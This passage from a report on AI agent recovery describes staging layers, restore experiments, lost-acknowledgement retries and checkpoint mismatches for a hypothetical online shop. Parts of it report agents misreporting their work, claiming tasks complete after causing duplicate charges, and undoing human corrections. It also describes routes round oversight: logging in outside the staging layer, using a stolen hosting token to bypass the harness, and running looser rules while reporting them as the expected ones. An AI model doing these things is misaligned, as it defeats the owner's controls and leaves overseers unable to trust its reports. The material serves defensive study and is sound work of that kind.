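| YoloFS | The user | The kernel layer, its command-line program and the harness setting that sends commands through it | The computer's administrator, or anyone who can run a program outside the layer as the user |
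| Atomix | A program, automatically | The adapters and the program that tracks the order of transactions | Any principal that can call a service without its adapter |
| Cordon | An automatic policy check, plus a person for some actions | The tool declarations, the policy and the sandbox | The harness's own login, when it runs a tool that Cordon doesn't cover |
| AgentRewind | Nobody, since changes to files take effect at once | The agent's judgement and the program that records checkpoints | Any principal that can alter the saved checkpoints |

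The user's account is a weak point for YoloFS. If the agent found a key that let it log in to the same computer over the network, it could start a program outside the layer. The kernel would treat that program's requests as the user's, so the agent could commit its own changes.

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a token from a file to send a request straight to the hosting company. YoloFS might have prompted for approval before the agent read the file, depending on the rules, but it wouldn't have held back the request. Atomix would have missed the request unless the shell itself had a suitable adapter. Cordon would have blocked the connection by default, but not if someone had allowed commands to contact the hosting company for other work.

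All of these systems offer more protection if the agent never holds the credential. The shop could store its payment and hosting tokens with the adapter, under a separate principal, so that a direct request from the agent's machine would fail. The services would then enforce the staging even if the agent bypassed the harness.

### Users who accept changes without reading them

Staging moves the decision to approve changes to the end of the task, but someone still has to make it. Automatic approval was a common cause in the incident reports, and a user who turns off command prompts may well accept staged changes without reading them.

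Staging makes the review easier. The user sees which files changed instead of a series of commands whose effects may be unclear, and decides once instead of dozens of times. "Deleted: `prices.csv`" is clearer than a request to run a script. But the job that built the Linux kernel ended with more than 100,000 files to commit, and nobody will read a list that long. None of these studies measured how often real users catch a harmful change in a review.

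The agent's own corrections still help when the user accepts every final result without reviewing it. In the YoloFS test, the damage would then have reached the real files in 3 of the 11 tasks, compared with 10 without YoloFS. This benefit depends on the agent trying to do the task properly. An agent under an attacker's influence could leave the damage in place and hide it among thousands of harmless changes.

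Fixed rules, such as Cordon's limit on the number of deletions, can catch some of what a tired reviewer would miss. The shop could also require a second confirmation for any commit that touches customer records or backup settings, and list those changes at the top of the review. The owner is more likely to read these confirmation requests if they are rare.

Such rules won't catch a small, plausible change, such as a wrong price in one row. Someone who notices the error before the retention period ends can still recover the old price from the backup made just before the commit.

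## Controlled experiments: does recovery restore the right state?

After a real incident, people rarely have a complete record of what the data should be, so it is hard to judge whether a recovery was right. In an experiment, researchers decide beforehand what a recovery should undo and what to keep. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026 and found that a restore can match the saved copy exactly and still destroy work the owner wanted.

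### Later work that a restore erases

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo an agent's unwanted edit to a text file. The simplest method puts back a copy of the whole file saved before the edit. A more cautious one does this only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. A three-way merge tries to remove the agent's edit while keeping later ones. They repeated each test on four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings, and all four gave the same result:

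| | Whole-file restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original is back | Original is back | Original is back |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit is lost | Nothing changes | Agent's edit is gone, later edit remains |
| Later edit on the same line | Later edit is lost | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

In all 8 trials where work had been done after the copy was saved, restoring the whole file erased that work. A checksum comparison with the saved copy would have passed every time.

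Suppose the online shop has a page that states its returns period and delivery time. At 10:00 the agent mistakenly changes the returns period from 30 days to 3. At 11:00 an employee correctly changes the delivery time from 3 days to 5. The owner notices the agent's error at noon.

| Version of the page | Returns | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Saved copy from 9:00 | 30 days | 3 days |
| After the agent's error | 3 days | 3 days |
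| After the employee's update | 3 days | 5 days |
| After a whole-file restore | 30 days | 3 days |
| After a three-way merge | 30 days | 5 days |

The merge compares the agent's version with the saved copy and with the current page. The saved copy differs only in the returns period, and the current page differs only in the delivery time. Because these changes are in different paragraphs, the merge can apply both to the agent's version.

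If the employee had rewritten the returns sentence instead, the two sets of changes would conflict, and the merge would leave the page alone until a person decided what it should say. This would protect the employee's work, but customers would keep reading the wrong returns period. A merge also compares only text, so if the employee had added "You have three days, so please open your parcel at once" further down, the merge would keep that sentence and the page would contradict itself.

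Even restoring the correct page doesn't repair all the harm. A customer who read the page at 10:30 may have kept an unwanted coat because the three days had passed. To put that right, the shop has to find the customer and offer a return.

### Undoing changes in Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also ran 16 scenarios with existing agent tools for Git and SQLite, a small database program. Each scenario used two versions of the data.

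The Git experiments tested a soft reset, a documented way to undo a commit that moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files alone. It worked after an ordinary commit but failed in both trials where the agent's commit had completed a merge of two branches. While a merge is unfinished, Git keeps markers that record which branch is joining which. After the reset, the files and the branch were as they had been before the commit, but these markers were missing. If a developer then commits the same files, the history doesn't show the merge, and Git may later try to merge the same changes again.

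The reset did more damage when a colleague had committed after the agent. The command counts back from the newest commit, so it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the newest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

In the SQLite tests, the agent's tool created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the new row. For changes to existing rows, the researchers used a better method: they saved the old value and wrote it back only if the agent's value was still there. In the shop, that would mean "set the price back to €20 if it is still €2". This fixed the wrong value, kept later changes to other rows, and did nothing if someone had since changed the same row.

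These tests show what the commands do but don't measure how often they cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to probe particular weaknesses, and none involved two people editing at the same time. But the results follow from how the tools work, and one such case is enough to make a procedure unsafe to run without a check.

*EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same loss in 300 tasks where an agent's harness was changed twice and the aim was to undo only the first change. Restoring the full earlier state failed because it always removed the second, legitimate change too. Methods that reversed only the first change did better, but their advantage was smaller when both changes affected the same structure.

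### When the change succeeds but the reply is lost

Restoring a backup can't undo a second charge to a customer's card, so a recovery also has to avoid causing one. Duplicate charges often start with a lost acknowledgement, where the payment company charges the card but its reply never reaches the agent. The agent gets the same error as if the request had never arrived.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with a missing reply. It runs each task in pairs, once normally and once with the reply removed after the change has gone through. It counts recoveries only among pairs where the normal run succeeded, so that an agent's general weakness at the task doesn't count as a failure to recover. A recovery must complete the task without repeating or omitting any effect.

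The main study had 2,880 pairs covering 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending an alert. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs and recovered in 46.7% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Under blind retry, which resends a failed request up to three times, 53.3% of trials produced duplicate effects.

The models in that study were small and old, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Sah and colleagues repeated it with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2:

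| Recovery method | Recovered, small models | Recovered, newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 42.8% | 21.5% |
| Idempotency keys, where the service supports them | 53.5% | 33.2% |
| Journal on the agent's side | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| Deduplication by every service | Not tested | 97.2% |

The journal was a restricted version of the one in EvoUndo, a system the same researchers developed. It recorded each request before the agent sent it, but was not allowed to query the remote service. After a lost reply, its entry showed only that the request had been sent and no answer had come back, just as it would if the request had never arrived. The journal therefore gave the system no basis for choosing between retrying and stopping, so the system retried by default. Sah and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to the full EvoUndo system.

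The payment company knows whether it has made the charge, so it can recognise a repeated key and avoid charging again. In the main study, only 3 of the 12 workflows used a service that did this, and the agents recovered every time in those three. In five workflows with no protection, blind retry caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. When the researchers added deduplication to all 12 workflows, duplicates disappeared. The 21 remaining failures came from invalid responses by the models or their providers.

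With so few workflows, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The jump to 97.2% is too large for that.

### Interrupted changes

Sah and colleagues also triggered the fault at other times. When the connection failed before anything had changed, all the methods recovered in about 78% of cases and a retry was harmless. When it failed partway through a change, blind retry, keys and the journal never recovered.

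Suppose the shop's agent is halving the price of 200 products for a sale and the connection fails after 90. Running the job again would halve those 90 prices a second time. A key for the whole job doesn't help unless the service can resume the job from product 91.

In the tests of partial changes, checking the remote system before retrying was the only method that ever worked. It recovered in 25.9% of cases, all in one workflow, where the agent could see that a new server was already running and continue from there. In another workflow, Git had left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. Checking could reveal the half-finished state, but the agent also needed permission to repair it and a way to do so. For data in the shop's own database, restoring a snapshot taken just before the job may be simpler.

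### Stronger models check first, but a check can come too early

Blind retry follows a fixed rule, so those figures don't show what a strong model would choose to do. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, decide for themselves. Li told them to perform each action exactly once. After a simple lost acknowledgement, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they looked up the result before trying again.

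The same models did much worse when the first request was still being processed than when it had already finished. In 56% of runs, they looked for the charge, found nothing, and sent another request, so both charges went through. When the network delivered one request twice, 74% of runs had duplicate charges, because the agent saw no error and had no reason to check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose an agent always completes its task within a time *T* when its original request is lost. To do so, it must send a second request before *T*. Now suppose the original request is only delayed and takes effect after a time *δ*. If *δ* is longer than *T* plus any lag before changes become visible, the agent sees the same thing in both cases. It therefore sends a second request in both, which creates a duplicate when the original was only delayed.

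Waiting helps only if someone knows the longest possible delay. In Li's simulation, a rule that waited two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs when every slow request took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs. With keys that the harness attached automatically, 94% of runs gave the right result and tasks took 1.5 minutes on average.

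Across the study, offering keys for every change cut duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. The agents used the keys without being told to, though a few changed the key when they retried. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate, so an owner looking for double charges should search the payment company's records rather than the agent's summary.

### Five ways to resume from the wrong state

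Wu and colleagues studied what happens when an agent goes back to a checkpoint and continues. Since no checkpoint restores everything, the agent may resume from a combination that never existed before. Their paper describes five ways this can happen:

1. The checkpoint leaves something out. An agent validates a settings file and records that it is valid. After a crash, the harness restores the record but rebuilds the file from an old template that nobody has validated.
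2. The restored parts come from different moments. An agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and records that they passed. The harness then restores the record from after the tests and the code from before the fix.
3. The outside world has moved on. A checkpoint contains a list of employees who should receive a document, and one of them has left since.
4. The agent takes a different path the second time. A release check runs a random selection of tests and finds a defect. After a rollback it runs a different selection, misses the defect and approves the release.
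5. The rollback removes the record of an external effect. An agent obtains a new login for a cloud service, but the harness rolls back before the agent has noted it. The agent requests another, and the first remains valid with nobody keeping track of it.

The stored checkpoint is sound in all of these examples. An attacker could also try to cause such a mismatch without touching the backup.

To measure how common the problems are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five agent systems, or 1,735 runs in total. They picked a checkpoint from each run at random, restored it with the system's own method and looked for mismatches. The table gives the share of runs in which each problem appeared, calculated from their counts:

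| System | State left out | Mismatched moments | Outside world changed | Different path | Effect forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | under 1% |
| All runs | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save the agent's progress but not its files. Hermes and Cline save the project's files but can restore them to a different point in time than the conversation. E2B saves the whole virtual machine, so the agent's own state always came back complete and consistent. Restoring the machine couldn't stop the agent from choosing a different path, and it had no effect on outside services.

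A mismatch counted if it involved something that could change the task's outcome, whether or not it did, so the percentages don't mean that two thirds of resumed tasks failed. An automated system found the mismatches, and the researchers checked every case by hand and agreed with nearly all of its findings. They advise against ranking the products, because the products save at different times. CrewAI, for example, saved its checkpoint at the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world that could go out of date. Rolling back to that checkpoint, however, discards all the work done on the task.

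Forgotten effects were rare because few of the benchmark tasks used outside services. The shop's agent, which sends emails and issues refunds all day, would run into them much more often.

### Why saving more often doesn't protect payments

Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 more workflows around payments, messages and changes to online resources. In each, they caused a failure after the action but before a checkpoint recorded it, then resumed the agent.

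When the agent acted first and recorded the action afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically by repeating the action. For the shop, that would mean paying a refund twice. Recovery went wrong in 93 workflows when the agent recorded first, because the action was recorded as complete but had never happened. The shop would then not pay the refund at all.

The researchers placed the failure at the worst possible point, so these numbers don't measure how often it would occur there by chance. They do show that changing the order doesn't solve the problem. The gap closes only if the outside service takes part, for example by recognising a key. The UndoBench results also suggest this.

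### Approvals after a restore

Resuming an agent after an approval can repeat the approved action and ignore a changed decision. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a live test in which an agent paused for a person's approval, received it and ran a tool once. The tester then resumed the agent again with a changed decision, but the agent ran the tool a second time with the old value. In two other live tests, resuming did not repeat the action, so the behaviour depends on the software and on how someone restarts it.

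The opposite error, in which an approved action never runs, is easier to overlook. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested CrewAI on retail tasks that paused for approval and then resumed. CrewAI kept all the approvals and correctly blocked every action the reviewer had rejected, but it never carried out 336 of the 672 approved actions. The business data was intact, but the instruction to return to the approved step was missing. After a repair to the scheduling code, CrewAI completed all 672.

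The shop owner could see in the restored system that a refund was approved and assume that the customer has the money.

### Choosing which saved state to use

The newest saved state isn't always fit to use. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhihui Zhang and Wei Liu give the example of a document with an approved version A and a newer version B that failed a check. If the agent then crashes, restoring the latest version will bring back B.

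The experiment used 4 scripted cases and 20 pairs of documents written by a model. A rule that restored the latest version chose the disallowed one every time, while a rule that considered the earlier checks always chose the approved one. Both rules restored the chosen version exactly, and the final document passed its test in all 24 cases because a later repair fixed the fault. Judging by the final result alone, the two rules would have seemed to work equally well.

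The researchers designed these cases to separate the two rules, so the perfect scores don't measure performance on real work. The final tests also checked narrow things, such as whether a required phrase was present. A bad starting version could contain other errors that such a test would miss.

Going back further than necessary also repeats work. In another experiment, a task failed at its eighth step. Restarting from the beginning took 16 attempted steps in total, while resuming from the last validated checkpoint took 9.

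Sometimes the right decision is not to resume. Zhang and Liu built 18 cases in groups of three. In each group, one case had valid evidence for a saved state and a safe next step, and in another the evidence had expired. In the third, the saved state was still good, but the result of an earlier request to an outside system was unknown, so any way of continuing might repeat the request. Their system resumed only when the rules allowed it.

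The rules need protection too. In one test, the researchers replaced part of the agent's software so that it ran under looser rules and reported them as the expected ones. The log was consistent and the run passed. Comparing the rules with a copy saved before the run exposed the change, but only after the action had happened.

### What agents do with an existing error

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether a capable agent, once it resumes, will notice what is still wrong and fix it. The study used 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary tasks, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. Twelve models each took over just after an error, with no help, with a warning that something was wrong, with the location of the error, or with a repair plan.

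The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% when given a plan. Some of the errors were impossible to fix. On two of the three benchmarks, the researchers also calculated scores using only the errors for which they had a working fix. The best model completed 54% of those recoveries when given a plan. Telling the models that an error existed, or where it was, made almost no difference for most of them.

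Agents often completed the task without removing the original error. This happened in 40 of 84 successful runs in one benchmark, which was run only with the open-weight models. Some of these runs left a duplicate payment in place.

Dokme and colleagues also tried correcting the error themselves before the agent continued. In 20 of 180 such runs, the agent undid the correction at least once. An agent could do the same after a restore if its conversation or notes still described the discarded state as correct.

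### Checks before work resumes

Suppose the shop's agent damages the orders database just after 10:00 and keeps working until the owner stops it at noon. The owner restores the 10:00 state to a second server and keeps the damaged one. Before customers or agents use the restored database, the owner should settle several things:

1. Find the later writes. Compare the two databases and list every row that changed after 10:00. Copy over the new orders and the changes that employees made. If an employee and the agent both changed a row, a person should decide what it ought to contain.
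2. Find the external effects. Ask the payment company for all charges and refunds since 10:00, ask the email service for all messages sent, and enter them in the restored database. If the result of a request is unknown, don't send it again until the company has confirmed what happened or the request carries its original key.
3. Discard test results from after 10:00 and run the tests again. A pass recorded at 11:00 applies to data that the shop no longer uses.
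4. Go through the approvals. Mark an approval as used if the payment company's records show the refund. If they don't, ask the person who approved it whether it still applies, and keep it on a list until someone has paid or cancelled it.
5. Update whatever the agent assumes about the outside world, such as staff lists, supplier prices and which account it is logged in to. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in saved states, most often "now" and "current state", whose meaning changes after a rollback. Exact dates and version numbers avoid this.

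*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) presents a checker that, given a requested restore, either finds every safe way to proceed or proves that there is none. It treats past calls and recorded authorisations as facts that a restore can't erase. A checker like this covers only the calls and rules it has on record, so it would miss an email sent through an unmonitored shell command.

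The agent should stay stopped until all the checks are complete, which matters more than the order of the checks. It should then start with a fresh conversation and corrected notes, because the old notes describe two hours of changes that are no longer in the database. Agents sometimes undo corrections, so the owner should compare the data again after the first few tasks, while the damaged server and the older backups still exist.
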